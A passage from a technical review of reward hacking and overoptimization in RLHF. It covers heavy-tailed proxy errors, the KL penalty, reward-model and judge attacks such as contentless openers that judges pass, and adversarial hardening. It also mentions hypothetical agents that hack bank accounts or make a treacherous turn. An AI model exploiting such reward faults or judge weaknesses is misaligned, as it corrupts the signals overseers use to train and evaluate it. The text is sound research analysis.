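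Other studies find errors that are common but limited in size. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models that compare an answer with a reference solution and return a pass or a fail. They submitted ten answers with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. On average across five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B passed these answers 81% of the time, Qwen2.5 72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. These errors have no heavy tail because the reward is always 0 or 1.

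Such openers can still ruin training. Zhao and colleagues noticed this when a policy collapsed into giving them, with answers of fewer than 30 tokens and a surge in KL divergence. Exploiting short answers can take little KL divergence because they need not be very improbable. Suppose the base policy gives an empty answer once in 500 million times, and that answer raises the probability of a pass by 0.5. The gain is then 0.025 per nat of KL divergence, more than ten times the gain from the Starling string.

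*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a test of process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Optimized tokens raised one 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. A related 7-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and a Qwen model's score fell. These scores are bounded too, so the large rise is not evidence of a heavy tail. But the differences between models are a reason not to generalize from Starling alone.

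Two other works study errors on more readable answers. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that exploits a known weakness, and finds severe failures in some categories across eight reward models. The benchmark counts how often the worse answer scores higher, which gives no information about the tail. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a long, wrong answer to a math problem that scored higher than 99.8% of all answers. One answer in 500 ranks that high, so ordinary sampling can easily reach an error like this.

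### Training on the failures

Developers can search for overrated answers and teach the reward model to score them lower. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy to write answers that the reward model being tested scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. They tried this method on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the tested model had ranked a worse answer above a better one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. When they instead trained a policy for too long on each reward model, the figures were 18% to 24%.

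These errors were easy to find, but they did not have to be huge to count. Even under the stricter criterion in the simulated experiments, an answer only had to score above average while its true value was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. An error of about two standard deviations is enough, and a normal distribution regularly produces errors of that size.

To fix this, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as preferred over an overrated one, then retrained the reward model from scratch and repeated the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. In the simulated setting, however, the best true value they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that the decline began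 later. The procedure took three times as much computing, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse. The search can also miss answers that both reward models overrate.

Tamber and colleagues hardened reward models against several kinds of small edits. Each attack changed a rejected answer step by step until the answer outscored the preferred one or the attack reached 512 steps. The table gives the success rates for a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting failed attacks as 512 steps.

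| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93% (98) | 63% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model | 95% (94) | 65% (272) |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99% (49) | 97% (83) |

The hardened model is harder to fool but far from immune. In RLHF with 8-billion-parameter models, policies trained on hardened reward models stayed closer to the base policy at the same β. They also had a small but statistically significant advantage with an AI judge, which preferred their answers in about 46% of comparisons and those of ordinarily trained policies in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. As in Bukharin and colleagues' tests, an attack counts as successful once a bad answer outscores a good one, so we can't tell from the results whether training also shortens the tail.

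Adding relatively few examples of the fault to the training data can be enough to fix a pass/fail judge. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 contentless openings, all labelled as failures, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge passed 0.1% of empty answers, down from 12.6% before any of this training. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a version trained on those alone passed 1.1%.

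*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) also reports better robustness when failures make up only 5% of the training examples, but does not claim general robustness. Finding every failure may be intractable, and the remaining failures could still have a heavy tail. *HARVE*, which requires no retraining, uses a small set of paired examples to identify internal features associated with exploits, then removes their influence from the layer that produces the score.

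Some newer designs run the search alongside the defence. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model looks for answers with high proxy scores while a second learns to detect exploits. A KL penalty keeps the searching model to plausible language. This restriction makes sense if the developer's own training uses a similar penalty, because the policy then probably won't find an exploit that the penalty keeps the search from finding. But the search doesn't examine gibberish, so a developer who trains with a weak penalty or none would still be exposed to exploits of that kind.

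The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that updating the policy and its evaluator together can make both converge on the same error. It recommends checking the evaluator against outside preferences or keeping strong adversarial pressure on it.

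## Training Pythia 1B with a heavy-tailed error

Theorems 1 to 3 describe policies with high scores and low divergence, but they don't establish whether training finds them. After comments from reviewers, Kwa and colleagues added to their paper a training run in which they deliberately gave the proxy a heavy-tailed error.

They trained Pythia 1B, a language model with one billion parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) in OpenRLHF, an open-source library for RLHF. PPO has the model write a batch of answers, then makes the tokens in better-than-expected answers more likely, while limiting how far each token's probability moves per update.

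Kwa and colleagues used the score from a reward model, also derived from Pythia 1B, as the true value. The proxy was this score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times "the" appeared in the answer. Answers had at most 256 tokens, and the rewards were not clipped. The researchers set a KL target of 0.5, so the software adjusted β during training. This kind of controller raises β when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when below, according to the page on PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*.

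Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later, its answers used the word a very large number of times, and the proxy passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the basic pattern of catastrophic Goodhart can occur in RLHF with a heavy-tailed error. They do not claim it is inevitable, because the result depends on training settings such as reward clipping, which would prevent it.

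Kwa and colleagues published two sample answers but no true-value scores, so the evidence about true value is thin. The later sample consists mostly of "the", so true value probably ended below its starting level. Each answer is limited to 256 tokens, so beyond some point each extra "the" replaces a useful word, and error and true value are no longer independent.

### Possible, ideal and trained policies

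A simplified version of the run shows how much three things can differ: the policies that exist, the ideal policy under the objective, and the policy that training reaches. Suppose the base policy writes "the" 5% of the time, independently at each of 256 tokens. Kwa and colleagues do not give a formula for their error, so suppose it starts at 1 and grows by 10% with each "the". An ordinary answer then contains "the" about 13 times and has an error of about 3.5. An answer of nothing but "the" has an error of about 40 billion, and the base policy would write it once in 10³³³ answers.

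Kwa and colleagues also do not say whether the KL target of 0.5 applies to each token or to a whole answer. The table is based on the assumption that it applies to each token, which allows 128 nats for a 256-token answer.

| Policy | KL per answer (nats) | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 3.6 |
| Only "the" in one answer per million, otherwise the base policy | 0.0008 | 40,000 |
| Only "the" in one answer out of six, otherwise the base policy | 128 | 6.6 billion |
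| "The" as 38% of the tokens in every answer | 128 | 13,000 |

The policy with a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats is the kind Corollary 1 describes. If true value is normally distributed, this policy can change average true value by at most 0.04 standard deviations.

The ideal policy for a budget of 128 nats writes only "the" in one answer out of six. An ideal policy also exists for a fixed β, because the length limit caps the error. That policy writes almost nothing but "the" unless β exceeds about 50 million.

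The Pythia run began more like the last row, producing sensible text with too many uses of "the". For the same divergence, this approach yields about 500,000 times less error than the ideal policy. Training still led to this approach because small steps were enough to reach it.

The run then went further, even though in the simplified model, answers in which half the tokens are "the" already diverge by 0.8 nats per token, well above the target. The controller may have failed to keep the divergence near its target, or Pythia itself may assign a high probability to another "the" after a long run of them, which would make the divergence of such text lower.

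A controller can easily fall behind. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the rule from the first work to apply RLHF to language models:

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e)

Under this rule β grows by at most 2% per update, so a millionfold increase takes about 700 updates.

### Errors that training can find

Training could find the error in the Pythia run because each extra "the" increases the reward. In the simplified version, about one answer in 800 contains "the" at least 25 times and has an error of 11 or more. Such answers lead PPO to make "the" more likely, so the word appears more often in the next batch, and even more often in that batch's highest-reward answers.

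*DAPO* (2025), which presents a training method of the same name from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains the limit on each update. Most algorithms stop rewarding an increase once a token's probability has risen by 20%, for example from 1% to about 1.2%. At that pace, "the" could go from 5% to 92% of tokens in 16 rounds. If the controller updates β once per round, β grows by no more than 37% in that time. Real training is usually slower, but β would still have to grow by many orders of magnitude to matter.

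When a reward spike is isolated, so that one text earns a billion points and similar texts earn nothing extra, the model has to produce that exact text before its reward can affect training. If the base policy gives the text a probability of one in a billion, this takes about a billion samples on average. DAPO samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts per step, or 8,192 answers, so a billion samples would take about 122,000 steps. Lambert shows a training run of about a million episodes, which would have a 0.1% chance of containing the text.

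A single appearance may not be enough to make the text common. Suppose the text is rare because its first token is very improbable, and the rest follows easily. After one update, the limit holds that token's probability to about 1.2 in a billion, so the text takes another 800 million samples to reappear. Making it common would take about six billion samples in total. But if the improbability is spread evenly over 256 tokens, each has a probability of about 92% and cannot rise by as much as 20%. The limit then never applies, and one large update could in principle make the text common.

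DAPO loosens the upper limit from 20% to 28% to encourage exploration. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) credits this change with allowing a large update when the model discovers a rare success. The difference is small for a single token, whose probability can rise from 1% to 1.28% instead of 1.2%, but it grows over many tokens. The looser limit lets the probability of a rare error rise just as much as that of a rare success.

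Real errors could be of either kind. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum version of the paper, mentions agents that exploit faults in a physics simulator to get values thousands of times greater than normal. If a slight exploit earns a slight bonus, training can build on it. The post also gives the hypothetical example of an agent that maximizes its expected wealth through a tiny chance of hacking its bank account. A failed hack earns nothing, so this error is closer to an isolated spike.

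### Where training ends up

The Pythia run supports Kwa and colleagues' view that training need not lead to the low-divergence policies. They describe an obvious change in the model's writing by the end of the run, rather than rare departures from otherwise normal text.

Their most rigorous argument concerns a developer who maximizes

σ(E[U]) − KL(P‖Q)

where σ is a bounded function such as the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (They print a plus sign before the divergence, evidently by mistake.) Take the Pareto proxy from the discussion of Theorem 1, shifted to have a mean of zero. The base policy then gets 0.5 on this objective. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers gets 0.9997, close to the upper limit of 1. By contrast, a policy that only improves a standard normal true value gets at most 0.53, because larger improvements cost more in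 divergence than they gain. Every near-optimal policy must therefore have almost no divergence. By Theorem 2, it also has almost no gain in a light-tailed true value.

The argument is sound but matters little for normal training, which would apply the bounded function to each answer's reward rather than to the average. An answer that occurs one time in 100,000 could then add at most 0.00001 to the average, however extreme its original score.

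The argument that a model with a capped divergence will trade quality for more severe errors applies directly to the Pythia run, which had a KL target. Suppose 1% of answers have an error of a million. Making these answers a tenth less frequent loses 1,000 points on average. Giving up a one-point improvement in a standard normal true value loses only one point and frees half a nat of divergence, which the model can use to make its errors worse. This argument assumes that the model can make its errors more severe. In the Pythia run it could, by adding another "the". A model can't do this if the large errors are in an isolated spike that it has never found.

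Kwa and colleagues also point out that any way of maximizing a heavy-tailed proxy leads to very high scores, and that extreme optimization can lower true value when error and quality draw on the same limited resources. The second point fits the Pythia run best, because "the" and useful words have to share the same 256 tokens.

But competition for space does not require a heavy tail. A light-tailed bonus of one point per "the" would raise the word's share from 5% to 99.9% under the ideal policy at β = 0.1. A larger β would solve that problem, since at β = 10 the share would rise only to 5.5%. With an error that grows by 10% per "the", β would have to reach tens of millions. Kwa and colleagues report no comparison run with a light-tailed error, so their samples alone do not show that the heavy tail caused the failure.

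### Would anyone notice?

The forum post originally said that someone who observed only a policy's actions could be unable to tell whether it was exploiting its proxy or copying the base policy. One reader replied that developers could look at the training data instead. The model can learn from extremely high rewards only if it receives some during training, and any that are large enough to change the policy despite being rare should be trivial to catch as outliers.

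The reader allowed one exception, for a model that had learned to pursue high reward, whatever its source. Such a model might work out how the reward function operates and produce extreme answers it had never tried in training. The reader considered this a much more specific and speculative story.

One of the post's authors called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author still worried about future training methods that optimize better and are harder for people to inspect. For example, an agent might simulate situations internally without acting them out, leaving no outliers in the reward data. The author had no particular sense that the field was heading that way.

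The objection is convincing for isolated spikes with current training methods. With 8,192 answers per step, a policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 answers would do so about once every 12 steps. If ordinary scores are near 1.5, a developer who logged the highest reward in each batch would notice the problem, but would still have to read the answer to find out whether the reward was an error or the answer was really that good.

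Gradual errors are harder to catch this way because the error rises across the whole batch at once. Early in the simplified version of the Pythia run, the best answers in a batch have an error of about 11 and typical answers have 3.5, so no answer stands out. Reading a few answers would have exposed the fault in that run, but a habit subtler than repeating "the" might go unnoticed for longer.

The post also warns against confusing rare, extreme actions with a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it has a good chance of seizing power. Such a system understands its situation and chooses when to act. A policy that exploits a heavy-tailed proxy doesn't need that understanding, and how often it takes the extreme action doesn't depend on a coup's chance of success.

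### KL penalties in 2025 and 2026

Adjusting β towards a target has become less common. According to Lambert, most developers now use a small fixed β or no KL penalty at all. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* still includes an option to adjust β towards a target. The *Config Explanation* for verl, another widely used library, shows the penalty switched off by default, with a suggested coefficient of 0.001 for GRPO. GRPO is a method related to PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

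A coefficient of 0.001 is very weak. On Starling's reward scale, even the string from the token search, which gained about 0.002 points per nat, would gain more reward than it lost to the penalty.

The penalty also depends on how developers estimate it. Calculating it exactly would require covering every possible text, so they estimate it from the model's own samples. For each token, let r be its probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the trained policy. The estimator K1 is −log r, and K3 is r − 1 − log r. Both give the right divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less.

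But an estimator with the correct average can still produce the wrong gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model). *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared subtracting each estimator from the reward, as in the original RLHF method, with adding it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly.

| Estimator | Applied to | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
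|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

These results apply to training on fresh samples from the current model. When K1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so it adds noise but no penalty for any value of β.

GRPO commonly uses K3 in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this produces the gradient of KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q), so it averages over the base policy's choices instead of the trained policy's. The difference matters for rare errors. Suppose training raises a token's probability to 1%. KL(P‖Q) is 0.15 nats if the base policy wrote that token once in a billion times, and 2.2 nats if it wrote it once in 10¹⁰⁰ times. KL(Q‖P) is 0.01 nats in both cases.

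A limit on KL(Q‖P) therefore does not limit the average score, even for a light-tailed proxy. If the score starts as a standard normal, raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1% would raise the average by 10, while KL(Q‖P) would be only 0.01 nats. Theorem 2 rules this out for KL(P‖Q) but not for KL(Q‖P). GRPO applies the penalty token by token to text from the trained policy, so these figures are exact only for a single choice.

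Shah and colleagues found that models trained with K1 in the reward did better both on the kind of math problems used in training and on science questions. They computed the reward by checking the final answer against a known solution, so the results do not show which penalty works best when the reward model is faulty.

### Training without the penalty

DAPO drops the KL penalty as unnecessary, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from the base policy anyway. Instead of a learned reward model, it uses a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other, with a deduction for excessive length. The resulting model scored 50 on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, compared with 30 for the paper's basic GRPO run. The paper breaks this gain down by technique but includes no separate result for removing the KL penalty, so it is not clear how much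 that contributed.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a model without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. Developers have still adopted the approach. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model trained with a variant of DAPO, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO's combination of correctness and length.

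Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among recent systems trained without a KL penalty. His own group tested a small penalty while training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group trained the final version without it. Developers of such agents now worry more about how far the model drifts from the slightly older version that generated its training samples than about how far it is from the base policy.

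Lambert cites evidence that when several solutions earn high reward, reinforcement learning tends to find those close to the original model, because it learns from the model's own samples. A model trained without the penalty therefore does not necessarily go wherever the proxy is highest. This tendency gives some protection against isolated spikes in the proxy, but much less against errors that raise the reward at every step.

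The theorems apply to this kind of training to different degrees:

- Theorem 2 still limits the gain in a light-tailed true value at any given KL(P‖Q), but no penalty now keeps that divergence small.
- Theorems 1 and 3 still apply to a heavy-tailed proxy, but without a penalty an optimizer has no reason to prefer low-divergence policies to ones that give extreme answers all the time. Theorem 3 also requires actions with certain results, which an agent using outside tools may not have.
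- Theorem 4 comes closest to describing the removal of the penalty, because β goes to zero. But it requires a true value without an upper limit, and correctness on a math problem has one.
- Theorems 5 and 6 concern ever higher thresholds, and a reward that is either 1 or −1 has only one useful threshold.

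## Explaining measured overoptimization curves

Kwa and colleagues added a heavy-tailed error to their Pythia run by hand, but ordinary reward models can also fail under optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of this, in which true value rose and then fell as optimization increased. Independent, light-tailed error would not normally produce this pattern, yet the reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed.

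### A reward model in place of people

Tracing a whole curve with human judges would be expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, and treated its score as the true value. They generated 100,000 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, always labeling the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

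They then optimized each proxy and tracked the gold score. Most experiments used a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters as the policy, and either best-of-n or PPO as the optimizer. They set the KL penalty to zero except when testing its effect. They shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

This design gives every answer a known true value, but it doesn't account for the gold model's own mistakes. One sample question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The gold model scored the correct answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and an answer about potholes at 0.55.

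### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and R(d) the average gold score at that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, and this β is not the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well.

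They plot their values of α and β without printing them, but we can find the peaks in terms of α and β. The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). It returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

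The table shows the gain as a share of its peak, calculated from the formulas. The shares are the same for all positive α and β.

| KL relative to the peak's | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| Twice | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 4 times | 0 | 0.61 |
| 7.4 times | −1.95 | 0 |
| 10 times | −3.68 | −0.48 |

Larger proxies had smaller values of β in both formulas. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit proxies of every size, so a smaller β meant a later and higher peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

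Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both for the gold score to peak and for it to decline afterward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

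Both formulas eventually predict a gold score below the base policy's, and Gao and colleagues describe the limit as an unbounded loss. If the best-of-n score fell below its starting level, error and true value could not be independent. But under the best-of-n formula, the score returns to its starting level within the tested range only if it peaks by about n = 32. If it peaks at n = 100, the return would take about five million answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues describe declines from a peak but don't report a gold score below the starting level, so a loss relative to the base policy remains an extrapolation.

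### The regressional identity

Gao and colleagues also worked out what random noise alone would do. If true value and error are independent and both normal, then

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X))

This is the fixed discount for normal error from the discussion of single scores, stated here for arbitrary mean values. They prove that it also holds approximately when true value is normal and the error is confined to a very narrow range, however the error is distributed within that range.

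Under this identity, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must come either from noise with a different distribution or from something other than noise.

They suggest that noise reduces the gain from the start, which makes α smaller than the corresponding slope for the proxy score. For example, suppose true value has variance 1 and normal error has variance 0.25. An ideal policy then gains 1.58 points of proxy score and 1.26 points of true value for each unit of d, and the gap of 0.32 is due to noise.

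"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the β term mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length. An optimizer can then make answers much longer than any the proxy was trained on, past the point where length improves them.

### Three explanations for the decline

Kwa and colleagues noticed that their theorems do not predict these curves if reward models have light-tailed, independent errors. They think the most likely explanation is that error depends on true value. A policy optimized for high error may activate features in the proxy that are bad by the true standard. They call for more research into why answers with large errors have low true value.

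In a footnote, they offer two alternatives. A better search might find heavy tails in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while open ones do not. They write that Theorem 1 would then explain the results directly, but that can't be right for best-of-n, which would need an enormous n to reach the policies in Theorem 1. The relevant result is Theorem 5, which also applies to best-of-n.

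The table gives the predictions for best-of-n when true value is normal.

| Error | Average true value as n grows |
|---|---|
| Independent, normal | Keeps growing |
| Independent, lighter than every exponential but not log-concave | Eventually grows without limit, but may fall for a while first |
| Independent, power law | Rises, then falls back towards the starting level but never below it |
| Dependent on true value | May keep growing, level off, or fall below the starting level |

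The second row weakens the puzzle slightly. Light-tailed, independent error can cause a decline over a limited range, as in the earlier example of a rare 1,000-point fault, although normal error cannot.

In reinforcement learning, a fall below the starting level would not necessarily show dependence, because PPO may treat answers with equal scores differently.

### What the proxy scores reveal

Gao and colleagues' proxy scores provide evidence about the tail of their reward models. The average proxy score of the best of n answers should grow with n at different rates depending on whether the proxy's upper tail is light or heavy. The table gives the expected rise, in standard deviations, calculated from the formulas for three distributions.

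| n | √KL | Normal | Exponential | Power law, 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 10.6 | 59.5 |

Plotted against √KL, the normal column is almost a straight line, while the other two curve sharply upwards. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores under best-of-n followed a nearly straight line that bent slightly downwards. That suggests the scores' upper tail was no heavier than a normal distribution's over the range they tested.

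If the error is independent, its upper tail must then be light too. Answers too rare to appear in these samples could still give the proxy a heavy tail, but they could not have caused a decline within the samples. Gao and colleagues' data are therefore evidence against independent, heavy-tailed error as the explanation for their best-of-n curves. The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning, which moved much further from the base policy, though the proxy scores there also grew roughly in line with √KL.

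### Why a trained proxy's error depends on true value

The way reward models are trained also gives a reason to expect the error and true value to be dependent. Training pushes a reward model towards the best prediction of true value it can make from the features it detects. Suppose it succeeds on the base policy's answers, so that those scoring u have an average true value of u. The error is then uncorrelated with the score. Since V = U − X, the covariance between error and true value is −Var(X). This negative correlation means that the proxy tends to underrate excellent answers and overrate poor ones.

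This kind of dependence is harmless, because the scores don't need to be adjusted downward. It means independence is a poor model of a well-trained proxy, but it doesn't explain why true value falls. True value falls only if the proxy's predictions fail at the highest scores, as in Gao and colleagues' example of answer length.

### Different errors, nearly the same curve

A smooth rise and fall over a limited range is weak evidence of its cause. Suppose a proxy measures a standard normal true value perfectly, apart from one of these faults:

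- One answer in 1,000, chosen at random, gets a huge error. The errors vary so much in size that the largest one decides which faulty answer wins. This error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value.
- One answer in 1,400 has a true value of −1 but a score of 9. This error is always either 0 or 10, so it is bounded, but it depends on true value.

In both cases, a faulty answer wins whenever the samples include one. The table gives the winner's average true value, calculated from the chance that the samples include a faulty answer and the expected maximum of n normal draws.

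| n | KL (nats) | Heavy-tailed, independent | Bounded, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 300 | 4.7 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 3,000 | 7.0 | 0.18 | −0.47 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

Someone who stopped at n = 300 would already see the decline but could not tell from true value alone which of the two faults caused it. The proxy scores would differ greatly between the two faults, because they would never exceed 9 with the bounded fault.

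### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found similar curves without a separate reward model. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy directly on people's comparisons. They treat β · log(P(y)/Q(y)) as the score of answer y, where β is again the KL penalty, and adjust the policy P until preferred answers outscore rejected ones.

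Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Under all three methods, how often GPT-4 chose the models' summaries rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the constraint on divergence was weak, the models often did best after only a quarter of the training data.

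The smallest model began to decline almost immediately. The largest declined little or not at all under one method, IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the training comparisons leave too much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. A policy can therefore get worse even if training does not search for errors in a fixed reward model.

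Their attempts to fit the curves also show that a good fit is weak evidence for a formula. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL did about as well. The quadratic in √KL is essentially the best-of-n formula, which returns to its starting level much sooner than the reinforcement learning formula. Neither can hold indefinitely for a win rate, because both eventually fall below zero and a win rate cannot.

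*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 2026 study of newer models, examines how the height of the peak depends on the amount of training data. Its gold model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, and its proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats.

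The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. Extra data raises the peak, but with strongly diminishing returns. The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, and when they added noise that reversed about a third of the preferences.

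The study's theory models true values as independent normal draws, only some of which appear in the training comparisons. With a divergence of K nats, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true value and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the familiar one for a normal true value. The second arises because a policy can select only among answers that the comparisons say something about. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), this bound is flat. It can explain why gains stop but not why true value falls.

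Collecting new comparisons during training may postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues consider k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k with a newly trained reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

Under this formula, k rounds make the peak k times as high and k times as far from the base policy as one round does. Gao and colleagues caution that this can hold only up to some number of rounds, because their formula must fail at very short distances. The extra rounds do not change the α term, so they would not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

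### Testing for dependence

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to record the proxy score and true value of the same answers as n increases. Gao and colleagues give such a record for the question about holes and water. The last column is the proxy score minus the gold score, assuming both are on the same scale.

| n | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy | Gold | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
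| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 | 0.33 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.25 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 | 1.23 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The gold score falls and then recovers, which one would not expect from the average curve. Gao and colleagues note that results for individual questions are less regular than the average, so a test would need many questions.

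With enough answers per question, researchers could randomly shuffle the errors among answers to the same question, keep each answer's true value, and recalculate the best-of-n curve. Shuffling preserves the distributions of true value and error but removes any dependence between them. If true value still fell, the shape of the error distribution would be enough to explain the decline. If it kept rising, the original decline would require dependence between error and true value.

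Multiplying all proxy scores by a constant leaves their ranking unchanged but changes the errors, so researchers should repeat the test at several scales. The 2026 study scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts with both the gold model and the proxies. This gives about a million pairs of scores per proxy, which would be enough to run the test for n in the hundreds and to show how the errors are distributed.

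## Capped, squashed and pass/fail rewards

A heavy-tailed proxy's high average comes from a few enormous scores, so the simplest remedy is to make such scores impossible. Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, which is true for policies with almost no divergence from the base policy. Under strong optimization, however, what matters is which answers rank highest, and a bound on the size of the errors can leave that ranking unchanged.

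### Three ways to limit a score

- Clipping replaces the score U with min(U, c), so every score above the cap c counts as c.
- A sigmoid, σ(U − r) = 1/(1 + exp(−(U − r))), runs from 0 to 1 and is ½ when the score equals the reference r.
- A log-sigmoid, log σ(U − r), never exceeds 0. Far below the reference it is almost equal to U − r, so very bad scores stay very bad.

All three defeat the construction in Theorem 1, because very rare answers can no longer add much to the average score.

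For a reward between 0 and 1, ψ(s) in the Donsker–Varadhan bound is at most s²/8, which limits the gain to √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, the gain is at most 0.012. This limit grows in proportion to the width of the reward's range, so a very high cap gives little protection.

With such a reward, a best policy also exists for every β, and it makes no answer more than exp(1/β) times as likely as before. This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at β = 0.01.

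### The ranking survives

A sigmoid preserves the order of scores, so best-of-n picks the same answer from squashed scores as from raw ones. If selecting on raw scores lowers true value, selecting on squashed scores lowers it by the same amount.

Under a KL penalty, squashing the reward changes the ideal policy but only delays the decline. For any strictly increasing transform g, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a weight proportional to exp(g(U)/β), which rises with U. Any rising weight can be built from steps, each of which favors all answers above some threshold t equally. The policy's average true value is therefore a weighted average of E[V | U > t] over many thresholds.

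As β falls, the steps at high scores outweigh those at lower scores, because exp((g(t) − g(s))/β) goes to infinity whenever t is above s. If scores have no maximum, the average moves to ever higher thresholds. Under the heavy-tailed conditions of Theorem 5, E[V | U > t] returns to its starting level as t rises, so the true gain vanishes here too.

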